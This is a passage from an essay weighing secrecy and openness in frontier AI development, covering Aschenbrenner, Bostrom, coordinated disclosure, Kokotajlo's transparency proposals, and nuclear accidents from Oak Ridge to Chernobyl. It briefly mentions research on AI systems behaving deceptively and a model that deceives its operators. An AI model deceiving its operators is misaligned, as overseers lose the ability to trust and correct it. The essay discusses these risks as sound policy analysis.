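Their framework covers deliberate misuse, and they only sketch how it might extend to accidents. It also leaves out most of the other benefits of openness, including public control over research. A result that seems better kept secret under this framework could still be worth publishing because of those benefits.

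### Buying time for safety

Secrecy can also reduce risk by making it harder for rivals to catch up. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thought a lead of one to two years would give the leading country a reasonable margin to make the technology safe. It could, for example, spend an extra six months on research into controlling its systems. A lead of one or two months would leave no room for this, because any pause would let the rival overtake.

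Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both the model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries needed to build the models. If a rival stole the weights of a system that could do AI research, it could run copies at once, and American laboratories would lose their lead. He thought algorithmic secrets might be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. Strict security would slow American laboratories, but he considered research at 90% of full speed much better than research that rivals instantly stole. His historical model was the physicist Leo Szilard, who campaigned to keep fission results out of journals.

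Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but a successful theft can stay hidden for years, so it is hard to tell whether he was right. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later check of the essay's forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Dubach also thinks that research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems has weakened the case for the essay's optimism about safety. This matters for the lead-time argument because a two-year lead is useful only if it is long enough to solve the safety problem.

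Security has not reached the standard Aschenbrenner wanted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The company kept its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by the most capable states now appears only among its recommendations for the whole industry. Tighter security also reduces employees' guaranteed access to information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, guarantees unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas the company had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

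The same policy is some evidence on whether developers would use a lead to improve safety. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, though a clause let it relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. The February revision dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic can still pause, but according to Williams and Freund, it will adopt stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

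This fits half of Aschenbrenner's argument, since a developer with rivals close behind has said it may not slow down. The other half, that a secure leader would slow down, is still only a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change its commitments whenever it likes. He thinks Anthropic will most likely face a strong, less careful competitor and have no significant lead, in which case he expects it to carry on.

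A leader may also want to use its lead for something else. Aschenbrenner himself thought that a lead of even months in superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage, which gives a government a strong reason to keep going. Bostrom raised a related problem in 2011. If a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from its enemy, inventing new ones faster may not lengthen its lead and may only bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner.

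*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares the dangers of a US government project like the one Aschenbrenner envisaged with those of lightly regulated private development. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. They rate the risk of misuse as low for a government project, because it would limit the spread of dangerous systems, and high for private development. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high for a government project and medium for private development.

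These ratings are two researchers' judgements, and a government project would differ from private development in many ways besides secrecy. Still, their research agenda for an international halt also includes security for model weights and algorithmic secrets. A halt would not last long if anyone could steal a model and continue the work elsewhere.

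## The case for keeping some things secret and disclosing others

Kantrowitz wanted outside critics to see how a project makes its technical decisions, and Aschenbrenner wanted to stop rivals from stealing model weights. A developer could in principle do both, and supporters of selective secrecy want it to do so rather than be moderately secretive about everything. They would object to a company that published its weights but hid its accidents, even though that company would be partly open.

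In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom, who had catalogued information hazards in 2011, gave a detailed answer in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He judged openness separately for science and source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, and goals.

### Bostrom's verdicts

Bostrom's doubts were greatest about publishing science and source code. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the last stage of a race to superintelligence is likely to be close. He worried, as Aschenbrenner later did, that in a close race a leader that paused for safety work would lose its lead. The leader would also struggle to accept a safety measure that made its system, say, a hundred times slower. The more teams are near the front, the more likely one of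 them is to go ahead without safeguards.

He thought that publishing early might have little downside, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. A project could therefore start open and close later. But a developer who can close at any time has made no real commitment to share the benefits of AI, and one of the main reasons to favour openness is the hope that nobody will monopolise those benefits.

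Secret science also helps large organisations, which Bostrom illustrated with a model he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of having any one necessary idea in a given period. Ten researchers who share their work then have a 65% chance. If an AI system requires three such ideas, the team finds all of them about 28% of the time, and the lone researcher once in a thousand. That makes the team 276 times as likely to succeed. If everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, the team is less than seven times as likely to find it. Publishing therefore makes it harder for a big organisation to monopolise advanced AI, but it also gives more small groups, including reckless ones, a chance of building it first. (If the scarce resource is computing power instead of ideas, publishing favours whoever can afford the most computers.)

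He treated data much like science and code, with the added need to protect people's privacy. Many data sets suit only one application, though, and would do little for a rival's general research.

Openness about safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. Developers get frequent objective feedback on whether a system is capable but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe, so outsiders have more to add on safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it while the developer collects most of the profit from capability.

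Bostrom thought that announcing what AI can do and what developers expect next helps society prepare and helps governments see when to step in, but might also spur rivals on. People also disagree about who should be told. Bostrom observed that technocrats might prefer to inform selected experts, while believers in direct democracy would object to leaving such a decision to programmers, executives and officials.

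He generally welcomed openness about a project's goals, plans and governance. Such openness helps projects with popular aims, and rivals who expect to gain from another project's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

These conclusions are tentative, and they apply to someone who wants to protect all future generations from extinction or permanent ruin. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to publish code, because faster progress might let those people benefit from AI within their lifetimes.

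### Giving good actors the advantage

Gregory Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages plausible bad actors relative to good ones, a rule that applies to any dual-use field. In his exchange with Bradshaw, Lewis explained that this often means telling everyone. Open publication is best if nobody wants to misuse the information, if those who do cannot use it or already have it, or if there is no way to reach only the right people. In other cases he would tell good actors first, which requires some secrecy. He thinks security services' habits are closer to the right balance than academics' are.

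Scientists have several options between publishing and suppressing a result. They can check who is asking for the details, publish a finding without pointing out how someone might misuse it, or rely on the practical skill needed to repeat an experiment, which papers rarely teach. Lewis and colleagues warn that such barriers may weaken as biology becomes easier to do.

Applying the rule requires estimating the quantities it compares. For H5N1 bird flu, Lewis and his co-authors suggest counting nature as one of the bad actors, since withholding the mutations makes it harder to defend against the wild virus. In software, security researchers who delay publishing flaws may fall behind criminals who trade tips freely. But if the researchers are far more skilled than the criminals, each publication reveals a flaw the criminals would not have found.

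### Telling defenders first

A June 2024 proposal, based on interviews with 66 experts, would apply coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, to dual-use AI capabilities. Someone who finds that a model can do something dangerous, such as its developer, a hired evaluator or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator would pass serious reports to defenders such as government agencies, other AI companies or firms that make DNA to order. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible to act before the public learns of the capability.

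The proposal describes a hypothetical case in which a company discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who alerts the US cybersecurity agency. Officials confirm the result, the company tightens its security, and together they use the model to find flaws so that infrastructure operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, to little effect. This approach works only if attackers either don't know about the capability or don't have access to a model that has it.

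In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass suggest sharing safety-critical information more widely, with civil society as well as government and industry.

Coordinated disclosure suits misuse better than accidents. It is fairly clear which agencies deal with biological threats and cyberattacks, but much less clear who should deal with a model that deceives its operators. Under the 2024 proposal, the developer may be the main responder if people risk losing control of a model, so the organisation that created the danger would also manage it. According to the proposal, there was also no clear way to settle a disagreement between a developer and its hired evaluator over how serious a finding is. Many of the experts thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which makes it hard to know what to report.

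### Kokotajlo's compromise

Kokotajlo wants the public to know sooner. In October 2024, he and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, published four proposals in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but agreed that the public knew too little to debate AI policy. Under their proposals, a company would announce that it had reached a major new capability, without explaining how. It could do this through a government institute that kept the company's name secret. The company would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, and its safety cases, with sensitive parts removed. The law would protect employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks.

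His 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project went further. It proposed that once a company's AI reached a specified score on certain tests, the company would publish its best internal results on every important capability, including results from unreleased models. The company would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model still in internal use, so that they could look for dangerous behaviour and study how to make the models trustworthy. The researchers would query the models through an interface, without receiving the weights, and the company would monitor them heavily.

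The company would also publish a safety case and keep it up to date. It would invite public comments and encourage its staff to post criticisms online without showing them to the company first. The staff criticisms answer Kantrowitz most directly, because employees who know of a cherished error could tell people outside the hierarchy. The weights would stay protected. Kokotajlo also wanted chief executives to promise publicly not to build AGI in secret, and governments to back the reporting rules with regulation.

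Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, though he expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate this cost. Ten thousand is also a lot of people to vet. If one in a thousand worked for a hostile government, ten spies would get access, and the company would have to rely on its monitoring to notice them. Kokotajlo is more confident about the danger of secrecy than about these remedies. Anthropic asks for less in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which supports requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks and system cards (reports on individual models).

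Taken together, the proposals recommend roughly the following.

| Kind of information | Who could misuse it | Who needs it to judge safety | What selective secrecy recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with the computers to run a copy | Testers, who can often work through monitored access | Keep secret |
| Algorithms and code | Rival developers and covert projects | Reviewers who need to know how the system works | Withhold late in a race, though some disagree |
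| Hazardous details, such as a toxin's genetic sequence | Criminals, terrorists and hostile states | Specialist reviewers and people building defences | Share with trusted people |
| Capability levels | Rivals deciding how hard to compete | Defenders, legislators and the public | Say what a system can do but not how; warn defenders first if it is dangerous |
| Safety techniques and safety cases | Attackers looking for gaps in safeguards | Outside researchers and the developer's staff | Publish, removing hazardous details |
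| Goals and governance | Almost nobody | Everyone the system affects | Publish |

Kokotajlo and supporters of coordinated disclosure disagree about when to tell the public about a dangerous capability. They could compromise by giving defenders a head start of fixed length.

### When safety evidence is itself dangerous

The main objection to selective secrecy is that the same information can be both hazardous and useful. Lewis and colleagues argue that nobody can neatly divide biological information into a safe part to publish and a hazardous part to hide. For example, the genetic sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin reported in 2013 would have helped a poisoner make it, but other scientists needed the sequence to check whether the toxin was new.

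Some evidence that an AI model is dangerous is itself unsafe to publish. To find out whether a model can reveal nuclear weapon secrets, an evaluator has to ask it for them. If the model answers correctly, the transcript proves the danger but also contains the secret. The evaluator might face criminal penalties for receiving it, according to a 2024 proposal. If a safety case left out the transcript, readers would have to rely on the developer's account of what happened.

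The usual reply is to show the full evidence only to trusted people. This eventually worked for the toxin, since other laboratories corrected the original findings once they had the bacteria. But somebody has to decide whom to trust, and a developer has a reason to prefer friendly reviewers. A commentary on the toxin case warned that holding back competing researchers for personal or commercial reasons is unethical.

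Limited access also slows discussion. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), by a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, describes months when only a tiny group there could discuss everything AI companies had shared for a risk report.

Kokotajlo's group now favours publishing much more. *AI 2040 Plan A*, its scenario from July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the accompanying *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, the public could see nearly all AI algorithms, code and experiments, while the weights and some of the training data stayed locked in data centres. The group argues that outsiders cannot properly criticise a safety case without knowing how the system works. It also expects companies to stop racing for better algorithms if they must share every discovery with competitors. That expectation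 reverses Bostrom's worry about source code, but it relies on an international agreement that limits how fast anyone can advance, and a single company that published its algorithms would not have that protection.

The group estimates very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under this plan. It puts the figure at 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site and released only edited reports, and at 14% if nobody could leave the site or send information out. If these guesses are right, nearly half of the progress would leak even with edited reports, so full publication gives up less secrecy than it seems to. The group admits that its members are not security experts and that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them if they could not hide the results.

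One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* pointed out that nobody could reverse the policy once the algorithms were public. Another worried that people could use newly published techniques to make existing models with public weights dangerously capable, and thought companies would still race because being first has advantages even when everyone shares. Bostrom similarly argued in 2017 that an idea's originator can profit from it for a while even after publishing it, because copying it takes time and effort.

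## Whether secret nuclear programmes made more dangerous mistakes

Kantrowitz expected secret projects to retain errors that open ones would correct. Nuclear technology is a good test of this because governments have developed it in secret since the 1940s and have later released many of the records. They kept designs from rivals, accidents from the public, and sometimes basic physics from the people handling the material. For each accident or near miss, it matters who lacked the information and what they would have done with it.

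### What the workers at Oak Ridge did not know

During the Second World War, the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the atomic bomb while plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the uranium-235 to fuel it. The US Army restricted communication between the two sites. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb would work, and that the workers under them knew neither.

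If too much uranium-235 comes together, neutrons from each splitting nucleus split others and start a chain reaction. In a factory, the radiation could kill everyone nearby, though the reaction would not level a city. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Feynman recalled that a chain reaction in water needs only about a hundredth as much material.

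The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the problem by chance. Oak Ridge kept getting its uranium measurements wrong, and he wanted to go there to see why. The Army at first refused, but he insisted. On his tour he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They saw no reason not to. The Army complained that his visit had upset people.

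From Los Alamos, Oppenheimer told Segrè to inspect the whole plant while two groups calculated how much uranium it could safely hold. Feynman went to deliver the results and found more hazards, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes further apart.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that nobody could follow them without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were given the explanation. The colonel agreed after five minutes' thought. Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations, and its engineers began redesigning the plant.

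This is the most direct evidence that secrecy inside a project can create danger, because the staff changed their behaviour as soon as they had the information. Telling them also gave away little, since physicists had published the effect of slow neutrons on uranium-235 before the war and a German physicist could have looked it up.

The story depends heavily on Feynman's memory, though, and his belief that the plant would have blown up is only his judgement. *Searching for a response* (2019), a paper on his wartime work, confirms that Oppenheimer sent him there to prevent a nuclear accident. But in *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* (1985), Callihan, who had worked on safety at K-25, was confident that designers there had recognised the danger early. K-25 was the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium as a gas, and Feynman's story is mostly about solutions and powders, so both men may be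 right about different parts of the site.

In August 1945 and May 1946, physicists at Los Alamos accidentally started chain reactions while stacking material by hand around a plutonium core. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists these two accidents first. Each killed the man doing the stacking. The second was Louis Slotin, one of the laboratory's leading experts on such experiments, who had taught Callihan the technique earlier in 1946. According to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, that experience led Callihan to put the controls of his own facility behind shielding. Slotin already understood the physics, so more disclosure would not have saved him.

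### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. He wondered whether it could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If their fusion released enough heat to make the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the fire would spread around the world. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity.

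The group immediately did more calculations and concluded that this could not happen. Teller's first estimate had relied on very pessimistic assumptions. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes on a physics forum, group member Hans Bethe said that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who was skilled at calculation and settled it.

In 1946, the year after the first three atomic explosions, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report, LA-602, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to a patch of hot air with the energy that the patch would lose as its electrons gave off radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it would escape without heating anything. The fire could spread only if the patch gained more energy than it lost.

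Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately overestimated it. The air still lost more energy than it gained from the reactions at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at more than 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists as saying that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could reach such temperatures. In a fireball that big, electrons would also pass energy to light, which would cool the air further.

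"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called a self-sustaining fire in the atmosphere unlikely but could not quite exclude some more complicated way of burning. Its last page asked for further work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experiments to support it.

The project kept the calculation secret from outsiders, so no independent physicist checked it before the first test in July 1945. Ord points out that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review than this calculation did. The scientists also badly wanted the bomb to work, partly because they feared Germany would build one first, so they had a reason to accept a reassuring answer.

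The conclusion that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere was correct, so disclosure would not have changed what happened. But a correct answer does not prove that the checking was adequate, because the people making the decision in 1945 could not be sure it was correct. The risk they took was the chance that the argument was wrong, multiplied by the chance of ignition if it was wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first was 1% and the second one in a thousand. The overall risk would be one in 100,000, which with about 2.3 billion people alive is an average of 23,000 deaths. If independent reviewers could have halved the chance of an undetected mistake, they would have halved that figure.

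The project could have had its analysis reviewed without publishing it. Ord suggests that it could have asked a second team of its own scientists to analyse the problem separately, or told some of them to make the strongest case against going ahead.

Secrecy towards the enemy could have been more dangerous. Ord quotes the German armaments minister, Albert Speer, who recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a fission reaction would stay under control. If the Americans had found that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, they would have needed to tell the Germans, since a German test would also have killed everyone.

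### Castle Bravo

The atomic scientists did get a later calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT and got about 15 million.

Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing, and they had removed much of it. But the very fast neutrons in a hydrogen bomb can also split lithium-7 into tritium and helium, leaving a neutron to cause more reactions. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

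Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands, including Rongelap, which the Navy evacuated about two days later. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

The fuel, design and expected yield were secret from nearly everyone outside the weapons programme, but the designers erred because they made a bad assumption, not because a colleague was hiding information from them. An outside physicist might have questioned the assumption, though few outsiders knew much about how lithium behaves under such conditions. Publishing the design for comment would also have helped other countries build the weapon. A second team with security clearances, like those that later reviewed American warheads, could have checked the assumption at much less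 risk.

Telling the islanders and the fishermen about the test would have helped only if the warning allowed for error. An honest announcement of a 5-megaton explosion would still have understated the yield by a factor of three. They needed a danger zone drawn for the largest explosion the bomb could conceivably produce, and the designers could have worked that out without revealing how the bomb worked.

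Ord uses Bravo to question how far anyone should have trusted the atmosphere calculation. The same laboratory later made a serious error, even though it had worked on the problem for longer and knew more. He thinks that with humanity at stake, the chance of a major mistake should have been below 1%. Bravo shows that such mistakes happen, but Ord chose it because it went wrong. To estimate how often they happen, he would also have to count the predictions for the more than forty American nuclear tests before it.

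### Two earlier Soviet accidents

Soviet secrecy about accidents was much more thorough. On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant in the Urals after its cooling system failed. The disaster is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city where the plant's staff lived did not appear on maps. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, some only after many months, and did not publicly acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

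Secrecy after the explosion kept villagers from protecting themselves and other engineers from learning about the hazard. Secrecy is harder to blame for the explosion itself. The plant's operators needed to know that the cooling had failed and that dried waste could explode. A public announcement would have helped only if outside chemists had then spotted the danger.

Reactor operators could have learned more from the next accident. On 30 November 1975, a fuel channel ruptured in the first reactor at the Leningrad nuclear power station and released radioactive material. The reactor was an RBMK, the type later built at Chernobyl. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but in 1976 a commission of the ministry responsible for the design recognised that the reactor's characteristics were at fault and recommended studying a faster emergency shutdown system. The people running other RBMK stations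 did not learn the real causes, according to a later Soviet inquiry that the International Atomic Energy Agency translated and published in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

### The flaw in the control rods

In an RBMK, water flows through channels in a huge stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. The water carries heat away and also absorbs some neutrons. Operators control the power with rods that absorb many more, so that lowering the rods should slow the reaction. The rods could do the opposite for the following reasons:

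1. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons and, hanging below it, a section made of graphite. When operators raised the rod, the graphite moved into the core and kept water from filling the space.
2. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below.
3. As the rod began to fall, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing section arrived.
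4. If enough other rods were already partly inserted, they started absorbing neutrons at once and outweighed this effect. If nearly all the rods were fully raised, an emergency shutdown could begin by increasing the power in the lower core.
5. The extra power turned more water into steam, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up again. The rods meanwhile took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

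For this reason, it was vital to keep enough rods partly inserted. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15, but the operators thought this minimum was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. The equipment that calculated the current figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to give a result.

On the night of 25–26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine could keep powering the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The power dropped much too low, and they brought it back up to only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. They ran the test anyway, with nearly all the control rods raised. According to a later calculation, the equivalent of eight rods remained in the core.

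At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms signalled a steep rise in power. Soon after, the control room log recorded severe shocks and rods that had stopped partway down. NEI, a nuclear engineering magazine, describes continuing disagreement over whether the rods started the runaway or falling water flow had already begun it. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods had probably been decisive, but accepted that nobody might ever know for certain.

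### Who knew about it

Soviet engineers measured the effect in late 1983, more than two years before the disaster, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania, and at about the same time in Chernobyl's fourth reactor. According to a translated letter on Forgotten Chernobyl, a website about the accident, tests also found a slightly smaller effect in Chernobyl's third reactor. Specialists suggested redesigning the rods and limiting the number that operators could fully raise.

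In *Chernobyl*, Alexander Shlyakhter and Richard Wilson blame secrecy for much of what followed. Shlyakhter had worked at a nuclear physics institute in Leningrad, and Wilson was a Harvard physicist who had visited Chernobyl three times. They found that the authorities had not told engineers and operators about the weakness in the rods, and had not told all of them about the earlier accidents at Leningrad and at Chernobyl's first reactor in 1982. They argue that people who do not hear about an accident can learn only from their own mistakes.

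Part of their evidence comes from Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test. He said he had not known about previous accidents at reactors of the same type. He had a strong interest in saying so. He served four years in prison, and in *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991) he blames the accident entirely on the reactor's design. But the IAEA's advisers also found that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident.

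According to the Soviet inquiry, the chief designer told other RBMK stations about the rod flaw after it was discovered at Ignalina. He promised to change the design but did not, and the stations did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. His proposed limit would not have been enough anyway, because it let operators raise all but the equivalent of three to five rods. So some information about the flaw probably reached Chernobyl's management, but the people at the control desk still did not understand what it meant for them.

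A clear warning would probably have changed the outcome. Operators who knew that the emergency button could increase the power would have had good reason to stop the test when they could not keep enough rods in the core. In the inquiry's view, the engineers' proposals might have prevented the accident. The designers evidently already knew how to make the reactor safer, because within six weeks of the accident the authorities had announced remedies, including a change that kept the rods from rising completely out of the lower core.

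The flaw survived even though experts had found it and suggested repairs, which fits Kantrowitz's account of a cherished error. Soviet engineers had already found several of the design faults that the IAEA's advisers thought an independent safety review would surely have exposed. To be effective, reviewers would also have needed the power to shut reactors down until they were repaired, which the Soviet regulator did not have.

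The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had led to detailed lessons about training operators and designing control rooms. These lessons were published, but the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on them.

### Secrecy after the explosion

In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented an unusually detailed report on the Chernobyl disaster to experts in Vienna. They blamed the operators and did not mention the flaw in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible and did not look for another. Western analysts then tried to reproduce the power surge with computer models. Some found that steam alone could not easily explain it and suggested that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts admitted the rods' effect at a conference in 1987.

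Outsiders with incomplete data therefore found a fault that the designers were concealing. They found it within about a year, but only because a reactor had exploded and they were trying to explain why.

According to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation, later told colleagues that he had not lied in Vienna but had not told the whole truth. Shlyakhter and Wilson report that another delegate, on orders from superiors, removed about six pages on contamination in Belarus and Russia before the meeting. The Soviet government classified its report at home, which kept Soviet citizens from reading a document that was available to Americans.

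Secrecy about the Chernobyl accident kept people from protecting themselves. People in Kyiv did not learn of the accident for several days, and officials in Belarus, fearing a panic, stopped private appeals telling children not to drink milk. Radioactive iodine from the reactor had reached pastures, and cows passed it into their milk. Thousands of people who had been children in the contaminated areas later developed thyroid cancer, many of them because of that iodine. Clean milk for a few weeks would have prevented some of these cancers, and officials could have warned people about the milk without revealing anything about the reactor's design.

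### A secret programme with a strong record

The United States Navy has run nuclear reactors on submarines and ships since 1955, and their designs are classified. By the programme's own count, its reactors have operated for a combined total of more than 7,000 years, and its ships have travelled more than 170 million miles, without a reactor accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after flooding shut down its reactor and left it without propulsion, but the Navy does not count that as a reactor accident.

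Zero accidents in 7,000 reactor-years does not mean that the risk is zero. If the true rate were one accident per 2,300 reactor-years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. But a secret programme has clearly operated dangerous equipment for decades without anything like Chernobyl.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, gave a single office responsibility for reactors from design to disposal, including crew training. Its director serves for eight years, long enough to face the consequences of a bad decision, and reports to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The office's own inspectors at shipyards and laboratories answer to headquarters, so a local manager cannot easily suppress bad news. Captains write directly to the director about problems, and examiners regularly test crews on board. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian power stations,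 has also reviewed new designs under security restrictions.

Most of this oversight is internal, because the inspectors work for the programme. The commission's reviewers provide something closer to outside scrutiny, but they advise the Navy and do not license its ships. The Navy has also been building similar machines for seventy years, whereas Kantrowitz worried most about large advances.

The Soviet navy also kept its reactor designs secret. In 1961 the cooling system of a reactor on the submarine K-19 failed, and eight of the men exposed to radiation during the repair died within weeks. In 1985 a reactor on the submarine K-431 exploded during refuelling and killed ten people. Both navies were secretive, so secrecy cannot explain why one did so much better. They differed in how they built their reactors and trained their crews, and in whether someone reporting a fault could expect a superior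 to act on it.

American nuclear laboratories also shared lessons from accidents while keeping weapon designs secret. A 1967 review by Los Alamos National Laboratory describes 34 accidental surges of nuclear power in enough detail to show what caused each one. An operator at another plant could learn from it without learning how to build a bomb. If Soviet engineers had circulated a similar account of the Leningrad accident, Dyatlov's staff might have recognised their own situation.

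### What selected disasters can and cannot prove

Concealment is also common in disasters that have nothing to do with state secrets. Chernov (2015), in *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*, studied 45 major disasters and found hidden or distorted warnings in them. Seven of the eleven industrial disasters that the thesis examines in most detail happened in democracies. These seven include Three Mile Island, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the nuclear accident at Fukushima.

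Chernov identified about 30 recurring reasons why people hide risks, and national security was only one of them. Others include fear of looking incompetent, pressure to meet short-term targets, and friendly relations between companies and their regulators. In 2009, a turbine cover gave way at the Sayano-Shushenskaya power station in Siberia because vibration had weakened its bolts, and the flood killed 75 people. A similar failure had occurred at another Soviet dam in 1983, but the ministry did not widely share this with other stations. Managers at Sayano-Shushenskaya had known about unusual vibrations for months before the accident and had not warned the company's headquarters.

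An executive at the same company had earlier told Chernov that headquarters used its security service to find out what was happening at its stations, because managers preferred to send reassuring reports. People can therefore hide dangers without official secrecy. Classification makes this easier by giving them a lawful excuse and punishing those who tell outsiders, but most of the other reasons Chernov gives for concealment would remain if it were abolished.

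It is difficult to infer from these cases that concealment causes disasters, because Chernov and Sornette examined almost only organisations that had one. To know how much concealment raises the risk, they would also need to know how common it is among similar organisations that did not have a disaster. Suppose investigators find concealment in 90% of disasters. The table shows how much concealment would raise the odds of disaster under three invented assumptions.

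| Concealment among similar organisations without a disaster | Odds of disaster with concealment, compared with without |
|---|---|
| 90% | The same |
| 60% | 6 times higher |
| 30% | 21 times higher |

The disasters look identical in all three rows. Only the safe organisations differ, and researchers seldom study those.

Researchers would also have to look equally hard for concealment in organisations that had disasters and in those that did not. After a disaster, investigators search old letters for ignored warnings, and nearly every large organisation has some. Nobody searches the files of a power station that has run smoothly for thirty years, so concealment may seem rarer there than it is. Hidden accidents distort the comparison in the other direction. Before 1989, a researcher relying on official Soviet records would have missed the explosion at Kyshtym, and secret programmes would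 have looked safer than they were.

The effect of secrecy is also hard to isolate in the Soviet cases, because the Soviet Union combined it with weak regulators, pressure to keep producing electricity, and severe limits on criticism by the press and the courts. Any of these could have contributed to Chernobyl, and secrecy may have been partly a result of the others. Shlyakhter and Wilson list fourteen faults in the reactor and its operation. Only three are about withholding information or refusing to listen, and the rest include the reactor's design and the lack of a full safety analysis. This list doesn't support their article's subtitle, which describes the accident as an inevitable result of secrecy. A badly designed reactor with a weak regulator could have exploded in an open country, although critics there would have had a better chance of getting it fixed.

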